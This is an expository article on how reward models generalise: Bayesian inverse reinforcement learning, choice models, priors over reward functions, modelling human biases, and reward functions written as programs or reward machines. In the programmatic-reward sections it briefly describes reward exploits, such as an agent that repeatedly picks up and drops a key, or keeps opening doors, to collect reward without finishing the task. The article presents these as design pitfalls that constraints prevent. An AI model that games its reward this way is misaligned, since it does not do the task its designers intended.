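# Inductive biases in learned reward models: structured Bayesian models, programs and neural networks

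## What does a reward model learn, and what is an inductive bias?

A reward function is a rule that gives each state of the world, or each action in a state, a number for how good it is. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving scores, needs one to start. For chess, the rule can be as short as one point for a win and nothing for a loss. Nobody can write the full rule for "keep the house the way its owner likes it", so engineers have a machine estimate it from evidence about what people want. That estimate is a reward model. The best-known reward models score chatbots' answers, and developers train them on people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

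People reveal what they want in a limited number of situations, and a reward model has to assign rewards in all the others. How it does this depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is everything other than the data that makes it prefer one hypothesis to another. Some researchers specify this bias explicitly, as a probabilistic model of how a person chooses or as a reward function in the form of a short program. Others train a neural network, whose bias comes from its architecture, its training procedure and its earlier training on other data, and is much harder to identify.

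### States, actions and three kinds of data

Suppose a household robot sees a room only as ten yes/no features, such as whether the window is open, whether the heating is on, whether the lamp is lit and whether the floor is clear. A state is one full set of answers, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. An action is something the robot can do in a state, such as shutting the window, and it usually leads to another state. The owner likes some states and not others, and the robot must learn which. The simplest reward function gives 1 to every state the owner likes and 0 to the rest.

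*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses a more general form, R(s, a, s′), which gives the reward for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with each later step weighted somewhat less than the one before.

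The robot can learn about rewards from demonstrations, by watching the owner go round the house opening and shutting things. Inferring the reward function behind observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) addressed this problem for optimal behaviour. The robot can also learn from preference pairs, each made up of two rooms or two trajectories and a label for the one the owner preferred. Or it can act and receive rewards itself, for instance when the owner gives it a 1 or a 0 for each room it leaves behind.

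A learner that experiences rewards gets actual numbers, but if it sees only the total for each whole trajectory, it cannot tell how that total divides among the steps, as Skalse and colleagues prove. It also learns nothing about states it cannot reach.

### From choices back to rewards

Demonstrations and preference pairs contain no numbers at all, only choices. To get from a choice to a reward the learner needs a choice model, an assumed link between what a person values and what the person does. The usual one is softmax choice, which many papers call Boltzmann-rational choice. In the notation of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, slightly simplified, it reads:

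P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), with the sum over all c′ in C

Here C is the set of options the person had, c is the option they took, and r is a candidate reward function, which gives that option the reward r(c). The function exp raises e (about 2.718) to the given power, which makes better options exponentially more likely. The sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ in C, so that the probabilities add up to one. The coefficient β is how reliably the person picks the better option. Their choice is random at β = 0, and the probability that they take the best option approaches certainty as β grows.

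With two options, A and B, softmax choice becomes the Bradley-Terry model, the standard choice model for preference pairs:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β · r(A)) / [exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B)))]

The second form shows that only the difference between the two rewards matters. If a room is worth 1 to its owner with the window open and 0 with it shut, the owner picks the open window about 73% of the time when β = 1 and about 95% of the time when β = 3.

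Jeon and colleagues fit demonstrations into the same formula by treating each one as a choice from the set of all trajectories the person could have shown. Similarly, switching the robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on. In such cases, the learner has to guess which options were in the choice set C, and a wrong guess leads to wrong conclusions about the reward.

The remaining ingredients are a hypothesis space, which is the set of reward functions the learner can represent, and a prior P(r), which is the weight it gives each of them before seeing any data. Bayes' rule combines these with the data D into a posterior, the weight each hypothesis has afterwards:

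P(r | D) = P(D | r) · P(r) / Z

The choice model supplies the likelihood P(D | r), the probability of the observed choices if r were the true reward function. Z is the sum of P(D | r) · P(r) over the hypothesis space, and dividing by it makes the posterior add up to one. Suppose the robot has two hypotheses, "the owner likes the window open" and "the owner likes it shut", each with a prior of one half. Each hypothesis assigns a reward of 1 to the liked position and 0 to the other, and β = 1. The owner picks a room with the window open over one with it shut. This choice has likelihood 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second, so the first now has a posterior probability of 0.73. A second choice of the same kind raises it to 0.88. Z is often impractical to compute for realistic hypothesis spaces, and Jeon and colleagues note that many methods approximate the posterior or keep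 only the best-fitting reward function. Neural reward models usually keep only the best-fitting function.

The choice model is itself a powerful assumption. Skalse and colleagues point out that a judge whose errors follow the softmax model exactly reveals more than a judge who never errs. Choices without errors reveal only the order of the options, but a softmax judge errs more often when two options are close in value, so the error rate also reveals how far apart they are. Other patterns of error do not generally reveal these distances, but a learner that assumes softmax errors will infer distances from them anyway.

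### Why data alone never settle a reward function

Suppose the robot collects preference pairs all winter, and in every room it sees, the heating is on exactly when the window is shut. Compare two reward functions:

| Room | Reward function 1: "heating on is good" | Reward function 2: "window shut is good" |
|---|---|---|
| heating on, window shut (seen) | 1 | 1 |
| heating off, window open (seen) | 0 | 0 |
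| heating on, window open (new) | 1 | 0 |

On every room in the data the two give the same numbers. They therefore give the same softmax probability to every choice the owner made, and the same likelihood to the whole winter's data. In Bayes' rule equal likelihoods cancel:

P(r₁ | D) / P(r₂ | D) = P(r₁) / P(r₂)

So the robot ends the winter with the same relative confidence in the two reward functions as it started with, whether it saw ten pairs or ten million. In March, somebody opens a window and leaves the heating on. The robot should leave the room alone under reward function 1 and shut the window under reward function 2, and the data it saw over the winter do not determine which it does.

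Seeing more varied rooms would help the robot, but some rival hypotheses fit every possible demonstration. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to IRL, gives the extreme example of a reward function that is zero everywhere. All behaviour is equally good under it, so whatever the expert does is optimal. Less extreme rivals survive too. Suppose a stiff window opens half the time when somebody pushes it, and nothing after the push matters. Under one reward function, a push is worth 1 whether or not the window opens. Under another, it is worth 2 if the window opens and 0 if it sticks. The average is 1 in both cases. If leaving the window alone is worth 1.5 under both, an owner who goes by average reward leaves it alone, and a softmax chooser mostly does. Either owner pushes equally often under the two reward functions, so no amount of watching in this house will separate them.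 If somebody then oils the hinge so that a push always works, the push is worth 1 under the first reward function and 2 under the second, and pushing is better than leaving the window alone only under the second.

The stiff window is a simple case of a theorem by Skalse and colleagues. The theorem covers rewards that are learned in one environment and used in another where actions have different effects. For a broad class of data sources, including optimal and softmax behaviour, the learned reward can have any average value for the actions whose effects changed. This requires that the reward can depend on the next state, as it does in the window example. Skalse and colleagues also write that if an agent can reach very different states in the two environments, the learned reward will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

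The ambiguity doesn't matter while every hypothesis that fits the data recommends the same action. Either winter reward function will serve an owner well if they never open a window with the heating on. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that, for a choice model closely related to softmax choice, demonstrations under the same reward in sufficiently different environments can narrow down the reward much further. But the person has to act in those other environments first, and a reward model is usually needed before then.

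### Width of the space and shape of the prior

Gordon and desJardins quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", other than consistency with the examples. Even a choice as simple as fitting data with straight lines counts. In an example from AISafety.info, someone logs their energy level for a few days, connects the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines at both ends. The fit is fine between the points, but a month out, the line shows the person's energy still falling, with no lower limit. More data within the original range would not change this, because it comes from the choice to extend a straight line.

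Suppose the robot's owner now marks each room 1 or 0 without error. One learner assumes that a single feature decides every mark. For example, the owner might like all rooms with the window open, or all rooms with it shut. With ten features and two directions for each, this learner has 20 hypotheses. A second learner can represent any labelling of the 1,024 rooms. It has 2¹⁰²⁴ hypotheses, a number with 309 digits, and gives them all the same prior weight.

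The second learner learns nothing about rooms it has not seen. For every labelling that fits the data and marks a given unseen room as liked, another fits equally well and differs only in marking that room as disliked. The two groups of labellings have the same total weight, so the learner always gives an unseen room a 50% chance of being liked. Even after it has seen 1,023 of the rooms, two labellings remain, and they disagree about the last room. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* makes the general point in *The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, where it explains that a learner cannot generalise if it allows all yes/no functions and has no preference among them.

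The first learner generalises readily but is brittle. If the owner likes the window open only when the heating is off, none of the learner's 20 hypotheses is right, and no amount of data will add a correct one. With error-free labels, it will eventually reject all 20.

A learner with a wide space can still generalise if its prior favours simple rules. Suppose the second learner keeps its space of 2¹⁰²⁴ labellings, but its prior spreads half the weight evenly over the 20 single-feature rules and the other half evenly over all labellings. Each new room the owner marks halves the weight left on the arbitrary labellings, because half of those that have survived so far get that room wrong. A single-feature rule that keeps fitting loses no weight. So if the owner cares only about the window, this learner soon predicts almost exactly as the narrow one does. If the owner has some odd pattern of likes,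 the single-feature rules are ruled out and the learner can still find the pattern, though this prior doesn't help it guess the unseen parts.

An inductive bias has two parts. One is the width of the hypothesis space, meaning which reward functions have nonzero prior probability. The other is the shape of the prior, meaning how unevenly that probability is spread over them. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there, while one that starts at a billionth can still become the most probable. Width also enters the standard bounds on how many examples a learner needs. Machine-learning textbooks call the first part a restriction bias and the second a preference bias, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the same terms. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*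 (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) instead calls the width "support" and uses "inductive biases" only for the shape.

Their paper illustrates how the two parts combine by comparing three models. A straight-line model has narrow support, so if the truth is curved, it converges confidently on a wrong answer as data accumulates. A very large generic neural network can fit nearly anything, but it spreads its prior too thinly over possible image datasets to converge on a good answer. A convolutional network, which handles a patch of an image in much the same way wherever it lies, is also flexible, but it puts far more of its prior probability on datasets with the regularities of real images.

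Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends allowing every solution while preferring simple ones. He fitted a quadratic, a 15th-order polynomial, and a penalised 15th-order polynomial to data of varying size and complexity. The penalty grew with the order of each term, so the curve bent only as far as the data required. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the other two in every case. Wilson calls hard restrictions on the allowed solutions unnecessary and arguably undesirable.

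Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that a preference for simple hypotheses explains as much as it seems to. They know of theorems that connect a small or inflexible hypothesis space to reliable generalisation, but of none that does the same for the simplicity of an individual hypothesis without also assuming that the hypotheses which fit the data are ones the prior counts as simple. What counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe the hypotheses. If the robot's feature "window open" is replaced with "window and heating match", meaning that the window is open and the heating on, or the window shut and the heating off, the ten features still describe the same 1,024 rooms. But "the owner likes the window open" now takes two features to state, while a taste for a match between window and heating, which took two before, takes one. Given the same evidence, a learner with the prior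 described above would favour the taste for an open window under the original features and the taste for a match under the new ones. The designer's choice of features therefore partly determines what the robot concludes.

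## How does a structured Bayesian model infer what a person values?

In a structured Bayesian model, the designer specifies both the prior over reward functions and the choice model. The household robot used such a model for single choices between two rooms. But most behaviour involves many steps, which people often plan badly.

### Rewards behind a sequence of actions

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) sets out the basic method for behaviour over many steps. The method takes as input the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a record of which action an expert took in which state. From these it infers the reward function R, which here depends only on the state.

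An expert who looks ahead will sometimes take a step that earns nothing now because it leads somewhere good. Ramachandran and Amir therefore apply softmax choice to Q-values instead of immediate rewards. The Q-value Q*(s, a, R) is the total reward the expert can expect under R after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, with later rewards counting somewhat less. The probability of one observed action is

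P(a | s, R) = exp(β · Q*(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(β · Q*(s, a′, R)), with the sum over all actions a′

They also assume that the expert follows the same policy (a rule for what to do in each state) throughout, so the likelihood of the whole record is the product of these probabilities.

The prior can include knowledge about the task. A uniform prior suits a designer who knows nothing except the range of possible rewards. If most states probably don't matter, a prior that peaks at zero is better. For a task with a few goals among many worthless states, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior with one peak at high rewards and another at low ones.

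All of these priors treat each state separately, but a prior can also link states. Ramachandran and Amir tested this on adventure games in which a player searches a dungeon for treasure. Each state was a set of features, such as whether the player has the key and whether the door is locked. States that differ in only one feature often have related rewards. For example, once the player has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. A prior that linked such states recovered the rewards significantly more accurately than priors that didn't.

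The posterior is too large to compute directly. If each of the robot's 1,024 rooms could have one of ten rewards, there would be 10¹⁰²⁴ reward functions to check. Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from the posterior instead, with an algorithm they call PolicyWalk:

1. Start with a random reward function and find its optimal policy.
2. Propose a small change to the rewards.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under the changed rewards, and repair it if not.
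4. Accept the change if it raises the posterior probability. If it lowers the probability, accept it with a chance equal to the new probability divided by the old one.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Over many repetitions, the algorithm visits each region of reward functions in proportion to its posterior probability. It never has to compute the difficult constant Z from Bayes' rule, because Z cancels in the division in step 4. Step 3 also takes less computation, because a small change in the rewards usually changes the optimal policy little or not at all.

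To act, a robot needs to turn these samples into one policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that it should average the sampled reward functions and act optimally for the average. This policy has the lowest expected loss under the posterior, because the value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards. In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method estimated the true rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm from 2000, and its policies lost less reward.

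### The most probable reward function

Ng and Russell's algorithm has no explicit prior, but Ramachandran and Amir show that it returns the most probable reward function under a prior that peaks sharply at zero, provided the expert acts optimally and the learner sees the expert's whole policy.

*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) proved similar results for five IRL methods, including a version of Ng and Russell's that works from sampled trajectories. (MAP stands for "maximum a posteriori", the most probable hypothesis after seeing the data.) Such methods typically score a reward function on how well it fits the behaviour, and some add a term that favours certain reward functions over others. Choi and Kim treat the fit as a likelihood and the added term as a prior. Four of the five methods have a uniform prior and one has a Gaussian prior, so they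 differ mostly in their likelihoods. One likelihood depends on how far the expert's total reward falls short of the best possible total, and another on how closely the expert's actions match those of a softmax policy.

Choi and Kim also argue for using the most probable reward function instead of the average. Their example has five states in a row, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and none in between. One action usually moves right, and the other always returns to the left end. The best policy is to keep trying to move right. Choi and Kim gave a learner optimal demonstrations and a prior centred on the true rewards, with only the two end rewards unknown. The most probable reward function led to the best policy. Under the average one, the best action at the left end was to stay there.

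The average goes wrong because softmax choice leaves some posterior probability on reward functions under which the expert made mistakes, and the average includes them. This is consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, which covers expected loss over the whole posterior rather than the loss for one particular expert. In a simulated car race, a fast expert reached the goal in about 20 steps, a policy from the most probable rewards took about 25, and one from the average rewards took about 33. But a single best guess doesn't show how uncertain it is. A robot that keeps the whole posterior can ask its owner for another demonstration when the remaining hypotheses call for different actions.

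### People who plan badly

A softmax choice model treats every mistake as random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that assumes random mistakes will infer that this person likes smoking more than quitting, and it may predict their smoking very well.

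Evans and colleagues work in the tradition of Bayesian inverse planning, which is what cognitive scientists call Bayesian inference from actions back to goals. Their hypotheses describe a whole person, including their errors. Each hypothesis is a tuple of five components:

| Component | What it describes |
|---|---|
| p(s) | the person's beliefs about the world, such as which restaurants are open |
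| U | the person's utilities, which play the role of the reward function |
| Y | the person's type: no discounting, Naive or Sophisticated |
| k | how steeply the person discounts the future |
| β | how reliably the person picks the option that seems best |

The discount is hyperbolic, so an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Suppose k = 1 and each step is a day. Then $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person would rather wait for the $110. But when day 30 arrives, they will change their mind and take the $100.

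A person of the Naive type doesn't foresee such reversals. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and ends up eating there. Suppose a donut is worth 10 to her, the cafe is worth 18 and k = 1. The donut shop is five steps away and the cafe is seven steps away on the same street. At the start, the donut is worth 10/6 = 1.67 and the cafe 18/8 = 2.25, so she heads for the cafe. Four steps later, the donut is one step away and worth 10/2 = 5, while the cafe is three steps away and worth 18/4 = 4.5, so she goes in for a donut.

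Beth has the same tastes but is of the Sophisticated type, so she knows that she will buy a donut if she takes the direct route past the shop. From where she stands, that donut is worth 1.67. If a nine-step detour avoids the shop, the cafe is worth 18/10 = 1.8 by that route, so she takes the detour.

### The planner as a program

Evans and colleagues wrote these planners as probabilistic programs, meaning code that makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution over what happens. They used WebPPL, a programming language for such code. Their planner consists of two functions that call each other. In simplified form:

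```
choose(state, delay):
    weight each action by exp(β × value(state, action, delay))
    pick an action with probability proportional to its weight

value(state, action, delay):
    if the walk is over, return 0
    now   = U(state, action) / (1 + k × delay)
    later = average of value(next state, next action, delay + 1)
    return now + later
```

To choose an action, the person has to know its value, which depends on what they will do next. The second function therefore calls the first to predict their next choice. The Naive and Sophisticated types differ only in the delay argument of this call. For Alice, who is Naive, the call is choose(next state, delay + 1), so she imagines that her future self will weigh a donut against the cafe as she does now, with both still far away. For Beth, who is Sophisticated, the call is choose(next state, 0), which is how her future self will choose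 when the time comes.

To infer what someone values, the computer runs this program for many possible people and compares the results with what the person did. Evans and colleagues put the utilities, beliefs, discount rate and noise on a grid of values and calculate the likelihood of the observed actions at every point. Their prior is uniform over a limited range for each component. The inference procedure works on any such program, so a designer can add a new bias by changing only the planner. The utilities in these programs are numbers, but a reward function can also be a program.

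The result is a joint posterior over preferences, beliefs and biases. Given that Alice has accurate beliefs, the main explanations for her route are that she chooses very erratically or that she is Naive. If she is Naive, then with the numbers above, the cafe has to be worth more than 13.3 for her to set out for it and less than 20 for her to give in. Beth's detour narrows this range to between 16.7 and 20.

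False beliefs can also explain a person's choices. Suppose a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed. She may have wanted noodles, found the door shut and gone on to the cafe. A strong belief that the shop was open and a strong taste for noodles together explain her route, but neither does alone. The two are therefore positively correlated in the posterior.

### Two donut visits and one cafe visit

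In one example from the paper by Evans and colleagues, a person eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. The paper's model still gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. A model that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and must treat the cafe visit as noise.

A smaller calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose both donut visits took place when the person was passing the donut shop, and the cafe visit took place when they were not. The person picks the favoured option with probability 0.88, which is what softmax choice gives when β = 2 and the two options differ by 1. There are three hypotheses:

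| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the three visits | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prefers donuts | 0.4 | 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.093 | 0.037 | 0.21 |
| prefers the cafe | 0.4 | 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| prefers the cafe but yields when passing the donut shop | 0.2 | 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.681 | 0.136 | 0.76 |

The third hypothesis has half the prior probability of each of the other two, but after the three visits its probability is about three quarters. The two hypotheses in which the person prefers the cafe have a combined probability of 0.79. If the designer had left out the third hypothesis and given the other two equal priors, the model would have assigned "prefers donuts" a probability of 0.88 after the same three visits.

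The donut visits don't distinguish a donut lover from someone who yields to temptation, because both go in with probability 0.88 when they pass the shop. Only the cafe visit does, since it is 0.88/0.12 = 7.3 times as likely for someone who yields to temptation as for a donut lover. As with the heating and the window, the robot could not tell the two apart by observing more donut visits.

The conclusion also depends on the prior. If the third hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.05 and the other two share the rest equally, the donut lover comes out ahead, at 0.52 to 0.40. Evans and colleagues report that the result of 0.59 also depends on the prior, rising as they lower the prior probability of very noisy choice.

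### Do people draw the same conclusions?

Evans and colleagues invented Alice and Beth, so there are no true preferences to check the model's inferences against. They used human subjects' judgements as the standard, assuming that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in familiar situations. They ran three experiments.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw two episodes in which Alice or Beth seemed to prefer the cafe, followed by that person's route. They rated several explanations for the route from 1 to 3, including a wish for variety. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding temptation for Beth.

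In the second experiment, subjects saw no earlier episodes and were not told whether the walker knew which places were open. The subjects, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's, wrote their own explanations, and the researchers sorted these into categories that matched parts of the model. For example, they coded "did not know about the nearer donut shop" as the walker assigning a probability of less than 0.15 to the shop being open. The model's three leading explanations for each route were the same as the subjects', and in both cases false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above time inconsistency. Time inconsistency ranks lower in the model because it produces these routes only if the cafe's utility falls within a narrow range, and a uniform prior puts little weight on any such range.

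In the third experiment, 50 people saw the two donut visits and the cafe visit, and 54% of their answers favoured the cafe, compared with the model's 59%. The 95% confidence interval on the human figure is plus or minus 7 points, so it includes an even split. The share of people who give an answer is also a different quantity from one observer's degree of belief. The experiment is better evidence against simply counting visits, which would favour donuts, than for the model's exact figure.

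Experiments in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* also support the general idea. People's inferences from observed choices matched those of a model that works backwards from choices to preferences, and participants did not expect others to maximise utility perfectly. But a model that matches human judgements can still be wrong, because people can be wrong about each other. Evans and colleagues themselves list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority for further work.

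### Each bias needs its own model

Someone had to think of the third hypothesis in the donut calculation before the model could include it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives another example, a graduate student who loses sleep over a deadline and then misses it. The student probably underestimated how long the paper would take. Modelling mistakes as random noise can't capture this, because the noise doesn't favour underestimates over overestimates. A designer who knows about the tendency can build it into the model, but has to add a separate psychological assumption for every bias. The paper explores learning biases from data instead.

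Designers have continued to add biases by hand. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who plan with only some of the objects on the road in mind. A driver is more likely to attend to a set of objects if the set is small and if it leads to a good plan. A bias term makes particular kinds of object, such as patches of ice, more or less likely to get attention.

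Banerjee and colleagues then tested whether ordinary IRL could make up for leaving this bias out. They simulated a driver who tends to ignore ice and gave the IRL learner the true rewards for everything else. The learner could add a bonus for driving on ice and could adjust the noise and the discount rate. Its best fit still drove more erratically than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The simulated driver had crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted one crossed the first and largely avoided the second. An overlooked danger and a liking for danger produced different behaviour here, so the data could have told them apart if the learner had been able to represent the first. (For some other pairs of bias and preference, no behaviour can.)

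With the right bias model, Banerjee and colleagues could recover the strength of three attention biases from 12 minutes of simulated driving in real traffic scenes. But they assumed that the rewards were already known, fixed the list of possible biases in advance, and inferred the biases only from simulated drivers. Evans and colleagues inferred preferences and biases together, but in a small grid of streets.

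The designer sometimes also has to decide how many kinds of people there are. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) points out that a single reward function fitted to a mixed group of experts describes none of them, and that earlier Bayesian methods for mixed groups need the number of reward types in advance. Its method infers that number from the data.

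### The price of exact inference

Every extra component also means inference takes more computation. If five unknown numbers can each take ten values, a grid of all the combinations has 100,000 points, and the computer has to work out a plan for each. With ten unknown numbers, the grid has ten billion. Adding states also increases the computation needed for each plan.

Inference takes even more computation when the person can forget, because the computer has to consider what they might have remembered at every step. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *More Than Irrational*, model someone who looks at an object, walks down a corridor and has to turn towards a matching object at the end. At each step, the person has a fixed chance of forgetting what they saw. In this model, people with poor memories go back to check, while people with no memory guess. Zhu and colleagues give the amount of computation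 for exact inference as |S|ᵗ · t!, where |S| is the number of states and t is the number of steps so far. With ten states, going from five steps to ten multiplies the computation by about three billion.

Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem with a particle filter, which keeps a limited number of guesses about the person's forgetfulness and current memories and gives more weight to those that predict the next action well. Over 45 steps, the filter cut the error in the estimated rate of forgetting by 90%. The tests again used simulated people whose kind of memory failure the computer knew beforehand. Zhu and colleagues also had to train policies for different rates of forgetting in advance, because planning from scratch for every guess would have been too slow.

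Planning is the bottleneck in Bayesian IRL even without biases, because each new reward function needs its own Q-values. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces ValueWalk, which samples Q-values first and calculates the rewards from them. This is much easier than calculating Q-values from rewards, so ValueWalk scales better than PolicyWalk. Variational inference is faster. It finds the distribution closest to the posterior within a convenient family, but its estimates of uncertainty can be poor. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one variational method's estimates were too unreliable for deciding which demonstration to ask for next, and uses PolicyWalk and ValueWalk instead. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a new variational method as a step towards problems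 with more dimensions.

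## How can a reward function be learned as a program?

A reward function can be a program, like the planners of Evans and colleagues. It takes a record of what happened and returns a score. The learner's hypothesis space is then every program that can be written in some small language.

### A grammar as a hypothesis space

A designer defines such a language with a grammar, which is a set of rules for building larger expressions out of smaller ones. Programmers call a language made for one kind of task a domain-specific language. For the household robot, a reward program could give 1 to every room that meets some condition and 0 to all others. Three rules are enough to build the conditions:

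| Rule for a condition | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| one of the ten features | window open | 0.6 |
| not (condition) | not (heating on) | 0.2 |
| (condition) and (condition) | (window open) and (lamp lit) | 0.2 |

The probabilities turn the grammar into a prior over programs. To draw a program from it, the computer picks a rule at random, then picks again for every condition that the rule leaves open. A program's prior probability is the product of the probabilities of these picks. "Window open" takes one rule and one of the ten features, so its prior is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. "Window open and not heating on" has a prior of 0.2 × 0.06 × 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.000144. Each extra rule multiplies the prior by another number below one, so longer programs have lower priors. Some methods instead subtract a penalty from a program's score for each symbol it contains, which is equivalent if the score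 is a log-probability.

The shorter of these two programs starts out 417 times as probable as the longer one, but a few observations can reverse that. Suppose the owner marks rooms as liked or disliked, and each mark has a 90% chance of matching their real taste. The two programs disagree only about rooms with the window open and the heating on. A "disliked" mark on such a room is nine times as probable under the longer program. Three such marks favour the longer program by 9³ = 729 to 1, which outweighs its lower prior.

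With "and" and "not", this language can describe all 2¹⁰²⁴ ways of labelling the rooms, but the prior puts most of its weight on very short programs. Which programs are short still depends on the features the designer chose, as it did with the window and the heating.

### Goals that depend on the order of events

These programs take one room at a time as input. They can't express "sweep before you mop", because a room's ten features are the same whichever the robot did first. A program that takes the whole trajectory as input can express it, and the grammar needs only one more rule, "(event) then (event)". With ten possible events, this rule yields 90 goals made of two different events in order, 720 made of three and 5,040 made of four, without the designer having to list them.

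A reward machine is a compact way to write such goals. It has a few internal states and a table of moves between them, and each move carries a reward:

| Current state | Event | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| floor not swept | robot sweeps | 0.2 | floor swept |
| floor swept | robot mops | 1 | finished |

Any event missing from the table gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged. A robot that mops first gets no reward for it, and a robot that sweeps twice gets the 0.2 only once. The machine's state records what has happened so far, which the features of the room don't.

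### A program with holes

An engineer often knows which events matter in a task but not how much reward each should earn. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021), the engineer writes a sketch, which is a program with some of its numbers left blank, and the learner fills these "holes" using an expert's demonstrations.

One of their tasks, DoorKey, takes place on a small grid. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal tile, and the environment gives a reward only at the end. The sketch for this task has five holes. In simplified form it reads:

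```
reward for the latest step:
    reached the goal:   ?1
    unlocked the door:  ?2
    closed the door:    ?3, or 0 once these penalties would outweigh ?2
    picked up the key:  ?4, or 0 if the door has already been unlocked
    dropped the key:    ?5, or 0 if the door has already been unlocked
```

Careless numbers can ruin this program. If picking up the key earns 0.5 and dropping it costs 0.2, the agent gains 0.3 every time it does both, and it may go on doing so without ever trying the door. The engineer can rule this out with a constraint, ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0. Another constraint makes the goal worth at least as much as any other event. Zhou and Li treat the constraints as a prior that is uniform over the programs that satisfy them and zero everywhere else. (In practice they soften this to a penalty on the learner's best guess when it breaks a constraint.)

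Neural networks learn by following gradients, meaning that the computer works out how a tiny change in each number would change the result. That doesn't work well here, because a program's output can jump when a number crosses a threshold. Zhou and Li instead train a sampler, a neural network that holds a probability distribution over the values of the holes:

1. The sampler gives a mean and a variance for each hole. The means make up the current best program.
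2. The agent practises in the environment with the current best program as its reward function.
3. The sampler draws a batch of candidate programs, and the computer scores the agent's recorded steps under each one.
4. Another neural network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's trajectories from the agent's.
5. The sampler shifts towards programs whose high-reward trajectories the discriminator mistakes for the expert's.
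6. The procedure repeats from step 2.

Step 5 assumes that a trajectory becomes exponentially more likely as its total reward rises, which is softmax choice applied to whole trajectories. The sampler's distribution approximates a posterior over programs, but the discriminator's mistakes replace the usual likelihood of the expert's choices.

Zhou and Li tested the method on DoorKey and two harder tasks. In KeyCorridor, the agent searches several rooms for a key and then picks up a ball in a locked room. In ObstructedMaze, most rooms are locked, balls block the doors and the keys are hidden in boxes. The learner had ten demonstrations of each task. GAIL and GAN-GCL, which learn from demonstrations with neural networks, ended with returns close to zero on DoorKey and also failed on KeyCorridor. Agents trained on the learned programs reached high returns on all three tasks in fewer steps than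 agents trained on the environment's own reward.

On DoorKey and KeyCorridor, a single demonstration worked about as well as ten. On ObstructedMaze, performance held up with six demonstrations but dropped sharply with fewer. The learned programs also worked on larger versions of the tasks. For instance, a program learned on an 8 × 8 DoorKey grid sped up training on a 16 × 16 one.

The sketch contributed a lot to the success with one demonstration. It already lists the relevant events and the conditions under which they count, so the DoorKey demonstration has to determine only five numbers. GAIL and GAN-GCL had no sketch. The numbers also matter. When Zhou and Li filled the holes at random within the constraints, agents on a larger KeyCorridor grid took even more steps than agents trained on the environment's own reward.

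### Reward machines with holes

*A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022) applies the same idea to reward machines. In a symbolic reward machine, unlike in an ordinary one, a move between states can depend on a calculation over the whole trajectory, such as how many doors the agent has opened, and the rewards can be left as holes to be filled in.

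Both changes help on KeyCorridor. Agents trained with an ordinary reward machine and hand-picked rewards achieved nothing in five million steps. Agents did better with the same rewards when the machine also counted events. Changing two of the rewards by hand helped further, and rewards inferred from demonstrations worked best. Counting is useful because the agent has to open doors to find the key, but if every opened door earns a reward, the agent can keep opening doors and never finish. The symbolic machine rewards door opening only up to a limit tied to the reward for finding the key.

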